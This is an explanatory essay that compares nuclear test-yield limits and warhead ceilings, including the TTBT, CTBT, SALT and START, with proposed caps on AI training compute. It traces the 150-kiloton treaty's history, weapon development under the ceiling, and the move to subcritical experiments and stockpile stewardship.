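# Nuclear Test Yield Limits and Warhead Ceilings as Precedents for AI Compute Caps

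## What do the nuclear treaties and the proposed AI caps limit?

The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) agreed to two kinds of limit on nuclear weapons during and after the Cold War. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT) of 1974 limited the size of each underground test explosion. The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and the later Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) limited how many missiles, bombers and warheads each side could deploy. Some researchers want governments to restrain artificial intelligence by capping computing power, or "compute". Such a cap could likewise apply either to each training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, or to the total computing hardware that a company or country holds.

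The nuclear record is an obvious place to look for evidence on that choice, because weapons laboratories have worked under testing limits since the 1970s. How much of it applies to AI caps depends on what each treaty restrained. The SALT and START ceilings never covered a country's whole stock of warheads. The American laboratories were still setting off nuclear explosions while the 150-kiloton limit was the main restraint, and they came to depend on simulation and on experiments without nuclear yield only after explosive testing stopped in 1992.

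### Yield and test explosions

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, usually measured in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The TTBT capped test yields at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). Among the largest earlier tests, the American Castle Bravo released 15,000 kilotons in 1954, a hundred times the later limit, and the Soviet Tsar Bomba released about 50,000 in 1961.

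A modern strategic warhead has two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives squeeze a core of fissile material until it explodes by fission. Radiation from that explosion compresses the second stage, called the secondary, where fusion and further fission release most of the yield. The primary alone releases far less than the treaty's ceiling of 150 kilotons, so the ceiling mainly restricted full-power tests of high-yield secondaries.

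Weapon designers use test explosions to learn whether a new design works as they calculated, whether an existing type still performs and remains safe, or how the blast and radiation affect other equipment. A test produces measurements but destroys the device, so it does not enlarge the arsenal. A restriction on testing therefore limits the kinds of weapon that a state can develop with confidence, but the state can still build more of the kinds it has already proved. *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares the monitoring of a total test ban, says such a ban aims to constrain the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons. The United States already had measurements from a large number of tests when it stopped testing. By its own count, it had carried out 1,054 explosive tests by 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons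 Tests* (2025).

### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers, its parameters. In a training run, computer chips feed the model text or other data, measure how far its output falls from the target, and shift the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Each repetition consists of additions and multiplications on decimal numbers, which computer scientists call floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total over the whole run measures its size. For ordinary language models engineers use a rule of thumb:

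training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens of training data)

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 10^24 FLOP.

Comparing FLOP to kilotons helps explain the idea of a ceiling, but yield measures what a weapon does, while FLOP measure only what goes into a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty between the United States, China and other states that would halt AI development well short of superhuman systems. They accept that better algorithms and data will make models of a given training size more capable over time, "potentially much more". A 150-kiloton ceiling allowed the same explosive yield in 1990 as in 1974, but a fixed FLOP ceiling would permit more capable models each year unless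 something else slowed algorithmic progress.

Unlike a test explosion, a training run also produces a finished model, which its developer can copy and use at once. A ceiling on runs therefore restricts the product as well as the experiment. The TTBT did not directly limit arsenals. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an American government account from 1976, claimed that the treaty removed the possibility of testing new or existing weapons "beyond the fractional-megaton range" (a megaton is 1,000 kilotons). Larger warheads that had already passed their tests could stay on their missiles.

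### Event limits and holdings limits

The TTBT is an event limit. It restricts the size of each test but hardly restricts the number of tests. Article I of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974; University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy) forbids any underground weapon test above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. It requires each party to keep the number of tests "to a minimum" but gives no figure, so a state could comply with one test a year or with dozens.

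Any limit per event needs a rule for what counts as one event. Under the treaty's protocol, explosions within a circle two kilometres across and within a total of a tenth of a second make up a single test, and their yields are added together. Explosions a minute apart are separate tests, each with its own 150-kiloton limit. The TTBT did not apply to underground explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, which could have left a gap, so a companion treaty of 1976 put the same limit on each of those. Anyone who drafts a limit on training runs has to settle similar questions, such as whether a second round of training on an existing model is part of the original run.

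A holdings limit restricts what a party has at a given moment, regardless of how the party uses it. New START, the last of the US-Russian treaties, set this kind of limit. The difficult part of drafting one is the counting rules, which determine how many units a missile or a bomber counts as.

In the nuclear case the two sorts of limit barely touch. The number of missiles in a country's silos puts no bound on the size of its next test. With AI they are arithmetically tied:

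FLOP in a run = (number of chips) × (peak operations per second per chip) × (share of the peak achieved) × (seconds)

A limit on chips also loosely limits training runs, because a party with few chips needs longer to complete a large run, and the result may not be worth the wait. No warhead ceiling limited nuclear testing in this way.

### The agreements and their present status

| Agreement | Date | Thing limited | Number | Status in November 2026 |
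|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTBT | Signed 1974 | Yield of each underground weapon test | 150 kilotons | In force since 1990 |
| US testing moratorium | 1992 | US nuclear explosive tests | Zero | Voluntary; still observed |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) | Opened 1996 | All nuclear explosions | Zero | Not in force |
| SALT I (Interim Agreement) | Signed 1972 | Launchers for land-based and submarine missiles | Land-based: a freeze on new construction. Submarine: at most 710 (US) and 950 (Soviet) | Expired 1977 |
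| SALT II | Signed 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | Never in force |
| START I | Signed 1991 | Deployed missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | 1,600 and 6,000 | Expired 2009 |
| New START | Signed 2010 | Deployed warheads; deployed missiles and bombers; all launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 1,550; 700; 800 | Expired 5 February 2026 |

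A treaty's legal status is a poor guide to whether governments have kept its limits. The TTBT was not ratified for sixteen years, yet in 1976 each side separately announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The CTBT has 187 signatories but may never enter into force, because all 44 listed states must ratify it first. Nine have yet to do so, according to a 2025 declaration on the website of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

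In 1992 Congress barred underground nuclear tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so, which leaves the American moratorium as a policy that each president can keep or drop. In October 2025 President Trump suggested that the United States would test again. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, his energy secretary then explained that Trump had meant "non-critical tests", which produce no nuclear explosion. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 did not break the moratorium. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, described it as a chemical, non-nuclear experiment to improve the detection of other countries' low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). The Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi noted in its report on the experiment, *ABD'den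 nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests.

Nothing has replaced New START. Russian officials said in February 2026 that they would stay within the treaty's main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable in their declaration and no plan for arms-control talks.

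### Deployed warheads and the rest of the stockpile

The units in the table matter more than the numbers. SALT I and SALT II mainly counted launchers (silos, mobile launchers and submarine tubes). START I and New START also counted warheads, but only those that each treaty's rules assigned to deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) sets out New START's three ceilings, none of which covered warheads in storage. The broadest, a limit of 800, included non-deployed items but applied only to launchers and bombers.

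New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, while Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda* puts U.S. and Russian holdings at more than 5,000 each. Totals of that size usually include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so the difference overstates what either side could bring back into service. It is still substantial, because both countries keep reserve warheads that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers, and the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. New START is therefore an imperfect precedent for a cap on all the AI chips in a country, since it counted only the part of the arsenal ready for use.

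### The 150-kiloton period and the zero-yield period

The 150-kiloton ceiling was the limit that mattered for the United States from 1976 to 1992. Throughout that period, the laboratories continued to test weapons underground and could check their calculations against the results. The last American test took place in September 1992, according to the Hoover Institution.

The government needed a full substitute for nuclear tests only once the 1992 moratorium had stopped them. From 1993 it built up stockpile stewardship, a programme that maintains and assesses warheads through surveillance, simulation and laboratory experiments. These include subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 of them in the United States between the start of the moratorium and May 2024.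 A zero-yield rule allows them because it forbids only self-sustaining chain reactions, however small. The laboratories had used computer models and non-nuclear experiments long before 1992, but they could no longer follow them with a nuclear explosion.

An AI cap that permits training runs up to some number of FLOP still lets developers run real experiments below it, so its closest nuclear parallel is the period from 1976 to 1992. Stockpile stewardship developed under stricter limits, closer to a complete ban on training, so its successes and failures are not a direct guide to what researchers would do under a per-run cap.

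### Three kinds of compute limit

A per-run cap prohibits any training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the compute used to train some models already in use.

A developer who crosses a reporting threshold takes on legal duties but may still train the model. Such thresholds are easy to mistake for caps because both are set in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25. Above that level, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's dangers. The TTBT's protocol had similar thresholds below the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. A planned yield above 35 kilotons gave the other side a right to inspect the site, and one above 50 kilotons gave it a right to measure the explosion. The draft by Scher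 and colleagues also has a lower tier, starting at 10^22 FLOP, but the authorities must approve each run in that tier, which makes it closer to a licence than to a reporting threshold.

An aggregate compute cap limits the total AI computing capacity that an actor or country may hold. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Real examples are scarce, but an American export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came fairly close. It would have limited most countries outside a group of close allies to importing roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Unlike SALT and START, which limited both sides, the rule placed no limit on the United States.

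The draft treaty forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which keeps unmonitored clusters too small for a large training run. The rule is not an aggregate cap, because it sets no total for the chips inside monitored facilities. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. Sixteen of them at 40 per cent of that peak would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

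## How did weapons development continue under the 150-kiloton ceiling?

American and Soviet laboratories set off close to 500 nuclear explosions after the 150-kiloton ceiling took effect on 31 March 1976. In those years the United States deployed several weapons with full yields well above the ceiling. The officials who negotiated the treaty had largely expected this. They chose a limit high enough for most of their own programme to continue, and they left 21 months between signature and the start date, which gave the laboratories time to carry out large tests that the treaty would forbid.

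### Why the parties chose a threshold

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had pushed American and Soviet tests underground without limiting their size. In 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a complete ban to President Nixon, with a moratorium while diplomats worked out the details. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, turned it down. In June he told the National Security Council that the proposal let either side withdraw if other countries failed to join. Since China and France were clearly going to continue testing, he saw the offer as a manoeuvre against China. He also doubted that anyone could verify a complete ban.

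He preferred a threshold because the United States could go on testing vigorously and keep its weapons laboratories in business, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, a declassified record published by the State Department. Soviet designers, who had concentrated on large warheads, would have to work at lower yields. Monitoring the threshold would not be too hard if it was high enough.

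Nixon told the meeting that he "never thought that a test ban was any damn good", but he argued for this one because he expected an equal limit to restrain Moscow more. Congress tended to hold back American weapons programmes whatever the treaties allowed, and the Soviet leadership faced no such opposition. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, thought the bargain favoured the Soviet Union in purely military terms, because it could still catch up in the small, efficient warheads where the United States led, while the United States could no longer test at the high yields the Soviets had already explored.

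In March, Kissinger's advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told him in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip* that a threshold was the safest choice if he needed an initiative for political reasons, but called it "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance". The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the weapons laboratories, and the military chiefs opposed even a threshold because they feared it would lead to a full ban. By June the Defense Department and the AEC had settled for a treaty that would let the United States modernise its nuclear forces and certify the weapons it had deployed, according to NonPro Archive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (2023). They also asked for five tests a year above the threshold during a transitional period.

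Soviet motives are less well documented. Timerbaev, a diplomat who sat on the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that by the early 1970s both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads, including those for missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs), and so had much less need for very large tests. He adds that both wanted an agreement to strengthen détente. He was writing three decades later, but Schlesinger told the National Security Council much the same about American needs in 1974.

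### How the number became 150

Lodal and Sonnenfeldt first thought of the threshold as a seismic magnitude, because that is what a distant monitoring station records. Their highest option, magnitude 5.75, corresponded to about 140 kilotons in the hard rock of the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. They warned that other countries would laugh at such a high limit unless the two sides promised to lower it later. They still recommended that Kissinger suggest either that level or no figure until the government finished studying the matter. The Defense Department and the AEC proposed 5.8.

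American officials then decided that a limit on yield would work better than one on seismic magnitude if the Soviets supplied geological data. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, set the lowest acceptable limit at 100 kilotons, and by the June meeting the working figure was 150. Kissinger thought a 500-kiloton limit would be close to meaningless, because the monitors' estimates could be wrong by a factor of one and a half to two. Schlesinger saw little difference for the United States between 75 and 150 kilotons, and thought a lower limit might even benefit it.

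Timerbaev recalls that the Soviet weapons and defence ministries wanted a sliding schedule that would allow one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on downwards. The diplomats put the idea aside because it would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and because they could hardly present permission for a one-megaton test to the world as arms control.

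Timerbaev also passes on a story he heard from William Hyland, a former aide to Kissinger, at an embassy reception in 1984. In Hyland's version, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger cut this to 200, and Nixon brought it down to 150 at the summit. The American documents support this only in part, because 150 was already the working figure before Nixon left for Moscow. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit, Kissinger reported the American proposal of a single threshold at 150 kilotons, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev accepted it while complaining about the lack of a full ban.

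The parties also came close to limiting the number of tests. Soviet negotiators had proposed unlimited testing below about 5 to 10 kilotons and a quota for tests between that level and the upper limit. Kissinger rejected the quota because the Soviets could set off several devices at once, making the count impossible to verify, and because a quota would constrain the American programme. In Moscow, Brezhnev offered a softer promise to hold tests to a minimum, which Kissinger accepted and which went into the treaty.

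### The tests before the deadline

In his memorandum, Kissinger also passed on Nixon's order that the AEC and the Defense Department plan a programme to complete "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons by 1 January 1976. The two agencies wanted the treaty to start six months after that date, and Schlesinger told the National Security Council that three warheads could be finished by July 1976. When Nixon remarked that the United States could speed up its testing, Schlesinger replied that it planned to, with emphasis on yields above the threshold. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled that the Soviet Union had rushed through tests before the 1963 treaty took effect.

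Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed on the date of 31 March 1976 after a few minutes of haggling, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for their meeting. Gromyko had offered 1 January and then 1 March, and Kissinger had asked for 15 April.

The AEC's successor, the Energy Research and Development Administration, prepared for explosions of up to a megaton in Nevada during the 1976 fiscal year, according to its *Underground Nuclear Testing Program, Nevada Test Site*. Between January and mid-March 1976, the United States fired at least half a dozen devices above 200 kilotons there, one of them above 500. The last came two weeks before the deadline. For all of 1969–73, Timerbaev cites press reports of seven American tests above 150 kilotons, possibly an undercount, and official Soviet data showing 18 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union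 also held large tests on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in 1974 and 1975. The first effect of the ceiling was therefore to bring large American tests forward, and designers could still use the results after the limit began.

### Peaceful explosions and ratification

The Soviet Union was still using nuclear explosions for engineering work, such as putting out gas fires and surveying deep rock. Timerbaev counts 124 of them between 1965 and 1988, mostly small but some of 80 to 140 kilotons. The United States had given up its own programme after 27 explosions. No one could technically distinguish a device for digging a canal from one for a missile. Kissinger told Gromyko at another of their meetings that the United States could not put the treaty into effect until they had closed this "loophole" (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Conversation*).

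The negotiators wrote the text of the weapons-test treaty in about three weeks, but the companion treaty on peaceful explosions took them 18 months. They classified explosions by location, counting any at a declared test site as a weapons test and any elsewhere as peaceful. The same 150-kiloton limit applied to both, so a party gained nothing by calling one the other. According to the FAS summary of the treaty, a group of peaceful explosions could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but no single explosion in the group could exceed 150. The other side could send observers to check this whenever the planned total was above 150 kilotons.

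President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976. The Carter administration asked for hearings but put most of its effort into negotiating a full ban. President Reagan declined to seek ratification without better means of measuring Soviet yields. His directive, now in the Reagan Library, kept the United States to the 150-kiloton limit but allowed for a later decision to exceed it if an urgent need arose. The Senate approved the treaties in September 1990, and they entered into force on 11 December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

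### The test record

Testing slowed a little under the 150-kiloton limit but remained routine. The Arms Control Association's yearly tally gives about 230 American tests from 1977 to the end of testing in 1992, and about 260 Soviet tests from 1977 to 1990, including peaceful explosions. The Soviet total would have been higher if Moscow had not unilaterally stopped testing between August 1985 and February 1987. The United States averaged 17 tests a year in roughly the first decade under the limit, according to an inventory of known American tests on the FAS website. A later edition on the same site puts the average for the 1970s and 1980s together at 20.

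The yields are harder to establish. The official American list, available through OSTI, the Energy Department's document archive, follows the disclosure policy that applied in a given year and gives no yield for some tests. For most tests after March 1976, officials published only a range, either below 20 kilotons or from 20 to 150. These ranges show that both small and large tests continued, but not how many came close to the limit.

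The policy on large tests is better documented. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had predicted that the Soviets would test right up to the threshold while the United States stayed cautiously below it. The Ford administration instead decided to test devices with design yields of up to 150 kilotons, as Scowcroft told the agencies in 1976 in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*. Because an explosion can exceed its calculated design yield, the two governments agreed to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as matters for consultation rather than violations. Ford also approved procedures to make such breaches less likely, according to the Ford Library's *FY 1977 Underground Nuclear Test Program (FULCRUM)*.

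Some tests supported particular weapons and others supported research. In one set of plans for 1977 to 1979, published by the Office of the Historian, officials prioritized the tests most urgently needed for listed weapons and proposed deferring most advanced development work until late in the 1978 fiscal year. Carter's staff later wanted more basic science. In *Augmented Nuclear Test Program*, Brzezinski and Press described a plan to add research to the testing schedule and prepare the laboratories for a full ban. The laboratories' first proposal had not done enough toward either goal, so the White House brought in an outside panel to review it.

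### Designing a warhead larger than any permitted test

Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected a threshold to "inhibit, but not prevent" improvements to weapons above it, because designers could test some of them at reduced yield. In general, designers could test the primary, the fission first stage, at full power, then test it together with a version of the secondary built to release only part of its intended energy. They compared the measurements with their computer models, corrected the models where the two disagreed, and calculated how the full-yield version would behave. They could also check the models against full-yield tests from before 1976.

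Finally, designers had to extrapolate to full yield. A reduced-yield test could confirm that the primary set off the secondary as intended, but nobody observed the finished weapon at full power. The more a new design differed from those already tested at full yield, the less confident designers could be in the extrapolation.

The table lists five American weapons that went into production under the ceiling. The yields are widely published estimates, since the government keeps most official figures secret.

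| Weapon | Carried by | Estimated full yield (kilotons) | Production began | Share of full yield in a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W76 | Trident I submarine missile | 100 | 1978 | All |
| W78 | Minuteman III land-based missile | 335 | 1979 | 45% |
| B83 | Bomber aircraft | 1,200 | 1983 | 13% |
| W87 | Peacekeeper land-based missile | 300 | 1986 | 50% |
| W88 | Trident II submarine missile | 475 | 1988 | 32% |

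The W78 is weak evidence of what designers could do under the limit, because its development began before the deadline and the laboratories may have tested it at full yield in time. The B83, W87 and W88 went into production between seven and twelve years after the deadline. The United States could not lawfully have tested any of the finished designs at full yield, but the military accepted all three. Their designers had three decades of test data, including data from the large explosions of early 1976, and the B83 grew out of the B77, an earlier bomb project that the government had cancelled. The three weapons therefore show that an experienced laboratory could develop warheads with yields two to eight times the test limit, but not that a laboratory without that history could have done the same.

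An AI developer can likewise use small training runs to predict how a larger model would perform. The Americans could then build the bomb from their calculations, but a per-run cap would bar the developer from training the larger model.

### The debate over lower thresholds

Several senators thought in 1977 that the limit was too high to matter. Frank Church said in the hearings recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977) that 150 kilotons was so far above real military needs that it did not restrain either country's programme. John Glenn pointed out that both countries were working on smaller weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells of a few kilotons. Paul Warnke, the administration's arms control director, agreed that the treaty would leave much weapons development unrestricted, but he defended it as a restraint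 on new high-yield weapons and a step towards a complete ban. He saw no point in negotiating a lower threshold in between.

In 1974, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt considered lower thresholds. A seismic magnitude limit of 4.5 would have allowed explosions of about 5 kilotons in hard rock and 50 in soft rock, and a limit of 4.0 would have allowed about 2 and 20. They thought even the 4.0 limit would let the United States test enough to keep its existing weapons reliable and to study the effects of nuclear explosions on equipment. They expected only the 4.0 limit to seriously hinder countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

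By the late 1980s the debate had settled on limits of about 10 kilotons and about 1 kiloton, partly because of seismology. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that the United States could monitor a limit of around 10 kilotons with good confidence. A limit near 1 kiloton would be much harder to monitor, because a state could muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

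The two limits would also have stopped different kinds of work. At 10 kilotons, designers could still have tested many primaries at or near full power, but only a small fraction of a strategic secondary's yield. They would have had to base a new 300-kiloton warhead on tests at about 3 per cent of its yield, where the TTBT allowed 50 per cent. A 1-kiloton limit would have ruled out full-power tests of ordinary primaries too. Since everything in a two-stage weapon depends on the primary, designers would have found it very hard to vouch for a new design.

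Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the two American centres of warhead design, disagreed in two reports of October 1987 about whether weapons already in the stockpile made further explosive tests necessary. George Miller, Paul Brown and Carol Alonso argued in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* that the country still needed them. About a third of the designs that had entered service since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve a problem. The three scientists thought that building exact copies of old warheads was not a safe alternative, because materials, suppliers and skilled staff change over the years.

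Ray Kidder reviewed the same history in *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons During a Low-Threshold or Comprehensive Test Ban* and reached the opposite conclusion. He traced most of the faults to weapons that had entered service without adequate testing, many of them around the time of the 1958–1961 testing moratorium. The warheads of the 1980s had been tested far more thoroughly, so he believed the laboratories could keep them reliable by careful remanufacture.

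Kidder's explanation makes the one-third figure much weaker evidence, since faults in poorly tested weapons are weak evidence of faults in well-tested ones. It does not fully address the worry about copying old warheads with new materials and new staff, which no one had yet had to do for decades without nuclear tests. Kidder was also defending the upkeep of proven designs, and his argument is no reason to think laboratories could have developed new ones under a 1-kiloton limit.

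### Smaller warheads and better aim

American missile warheads had much lower yields in the 1970s than in the early 1960s, but the change came mostly before the treaty. The Minuteman II missile of 1965 carried one warhead of about 1,200 kilotons. The Minuteman III carried three of about 170 kilotons each from 1970, and the Poseidon submarine missile, in service from 1971, carried many more of about 40 to 50 kilotons each. The United States had deployed all three missiles before Nixon and Brezhnev met.

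Accuracy is a large part of the explanation. The distance at which an explosion produces a given blast pressure grows only with the cube root of its yield. To keep the same chance of destroying a hardened target such as a missile silo, the yield therefore has to change with the cube of the typical miss distance:

required yield ∝ (miss distance)³

A missile that lands twice as close to a silo needs only an eighth of the yield to be equally effective. A 150-kiloton warhead that typically misses by 300 metres is about as effective as a 1,200-kiloton warhead that typically misses by 600 metres. Smaller warheads also let one missile carry several, which planners wanted for its own sake.

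Schlesinger told the National Security Council that the pace of weapons development no longer depended on warhead technology but on accuracy and the design of re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. He said that even a complete end to testing would not severely damage the United States, although it would have in the 1950s. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt similarly judged that the Soviet Union had probably already tested the warheads for its new MIRVed missiles, and could make them capable of destroying missile silos by improving their accuracy and adding more of them.

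American yields did not keep falling under the ceiling. The 335-kiloton W78 replaced the 170-kiloton warhead on part of the Minuteman III force, and the W88 has nearly five times the yield of the W76. If the test limit had been pushing yields down, the effect should have appeared in these weapons.

The ceiling probably made some warheads less efficient. Schlesinger accepted that the United States might have to use "other than the optimal weapons", heavier for their yield than full testing would have allowed, and Reagan's directive noted that high-yield tests might prove necessary in the long term. The treaty may also have discouraged new designs at the highest yields. The United States introduced nothing larger than the B83 after 1976, but according to Timerbaev it had little need for larger weapons by then.

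## How do subcritical experiments and simulation replace test explosions?

American weapon designers first had to work without test explosions in 1958, sixteen years before the TTBT. President Eisenhower suspended testing at the end of October, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in November. Within eight months, designers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory suspected that four types of weapon already in service might produce a nuclear explosion in an accident. They could not hold a nuclear test, so they devised an experiment that stopped far short of a nuclear explosion.

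### Hydronuclear experiments, 1960–61

*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) traces the safety problem to boosting. A boosted primary contains a little deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Fission heats them until they fuse, and the resulting neutrons cause much more fission. Boosting made primaries smaller and more efficient, but designers could no longer easily keep the fissile material apart from the chemical explosive until the weapon was needed. They aimed instead for "one-point safety", meaning that a weapon gives no nuclear yield if an accident sets off its explosive at any single point.

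Nobody could calculate one-point safety reliably with the computers of the 1950s. Los Alamos held 29 tests of boosted designs from 1955 to 1957, and more than a third were safety tests. In June 1959 two of its designers reported that the outcome seemed to depend critically on where in the explosive the detonation began, so a weapon that had passed a test with one starting point might fail with another.

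Los Alamos staff reduced the fissile material in a weapon to far below the amount needed for a nuclear explosion, then set off the weapon's high explosive underground. They repeated this with slightly more fissile material each time until neutrons began to multiply, and used the trend to work out how the real weapon would behave. Eisenhower approved the plan after the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission assured him that no experiment would release more energy than a pound of high explosive. Los Alamos carried out 35 of these hydronuclear experiments in 1960 and 1961, and the Livermore laboratory carried out a smaller number in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released as much energy as four-tenths of a pound of explosive, about the amount in a hand grenade, while the TTBT's ceiling was some 800 million times higher.

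Los Alamos happened to test a safer version of one of the suspect weapons at full power before the moratorium, so the military could refit the existing bombs with it. In 1966 a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain. Chemical explosive detonated on impact and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the refit. For another weapon, not yet in production, designers learned from the experiments what a safe version would look like but not what its yield would be. They had to wait until testing resumed in late 1961, and then needed a long series of tests to reach a design that was both safe and powerful enough.

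Thorn and Westervelt conclude that hydronuclear experiments can add "essentially nothing" to the design of new boosted weapons, because boosting begins only after fission has released considerable energy. They also report that much of the laboratory's testing expertise had dispersed to other work in less than a year, and that the tests of the 1960s exposed faults in the stockpile that hydronuclear experiments could not have found. They worked at Los Alamos, which opposed the tighter limits on testing that Congress was debating when they wrote. Their point about boosting holds regardless of their politics, because it follows from the order of events inside a primary.

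### The zero-yield standard

The 1992 law that started the current moratorium allowed the president to conduct up to 15 more tests before the end of September 1996. President Clinton decided in July 1993 not to conduct them, and later that year Congress directed the Energy Department to set up the stewardship programme.

Negotiators of the CTBT then had to settle how small an explosion the treaty would forbid. The treaty bans any "nuclear explosion" without defining the term. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the Carter administration had planned in the test-ban talks of the late 1970s to keep the right to conduct experiments of up to 100 pounds of explosive equivalent. The Clinton administration at first wanted to allow 4 pounds, while some Pentagon officials wanted several hundred tons. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, studied the question in the summer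 of 1995. It found that tests of up to 500 tons could teach designers something about boosting, but that the existing stockpile did not need them. It saw little value in experiments limited to a few pounds.

That August, Clinton chose a zero-yield limit, with conditions that included continued funding for stewardship and a yearly judgement on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable. He said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the government could no longer certify a weapon type that it considered critical.

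"Zero" refers to the chain reaction and not to the energy. Physicists describe a chain reaction by a number, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one initial fission leads on average to a limited total:

total fissions = 1 / (1 − k)

The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. At 1 the reaction sustains itself, and above 1 it grows. The United States reads the treaty as forbidding any explosive experiment in which k goes above 1, even for an instant, but permitting a small number of fissions below that point. Only a few of the hydronuclear experiments reached criticality, so most would have been lawful under the zero-yield standard.

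The United States also reads the CTBT as permitting laser fusion, which involves no chain reaction in fissile material. A laser experiment at Livermore in 2025 released about eleven times as much nuclear energy as the largest hydronuclear experiment at Los Alamos, yet only the hydronuclear experiment would raise a question under the treaty. The drafters of any limit have to decide what to restrict, and here they chose a type of nuclear reaction rather than the amount of energy released.

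### Inspecting old warheads

Stewardship begins with checking the weapons. Every year technicians withdraw a sample of warheads, take most of them apart at the Pantex plant in Texas, and look for corrosion, cracks and chemical change. They rebuild others with instruments in place of the nuclear parts, and the military flies these on missiles and aircraft to see whether the other parts work.

For decades the standard sample was 11 warheads of each type a year. If a defect affects one warhead in ten, the chance that inspectors miss it in two years is:

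0.9²² ≈ 0.10

They therefore had about a 90 per cent chance of finding such a defect within two years. Rarer defects could go undetected for much longer. They would have about an 80 per cent chance of missing a fault present in one warhead in a hundred over the same period.

Some ageing is easy to predict. Tritium decays by about 5.5 per cent a year, so the military replaces it on a schedule. Plutonium changes more slowly. Its atoms decay by emitting helium nuclei, which knock neighbouring atoms out of place and leave helium inside the metal. In 2006 JASON reviewed the laboratories' research and judged that the plutonium cores, or pits, in most types of primary would last at least a century. In 2019 it asked for more work on ageing and urged the government to resume making pits.

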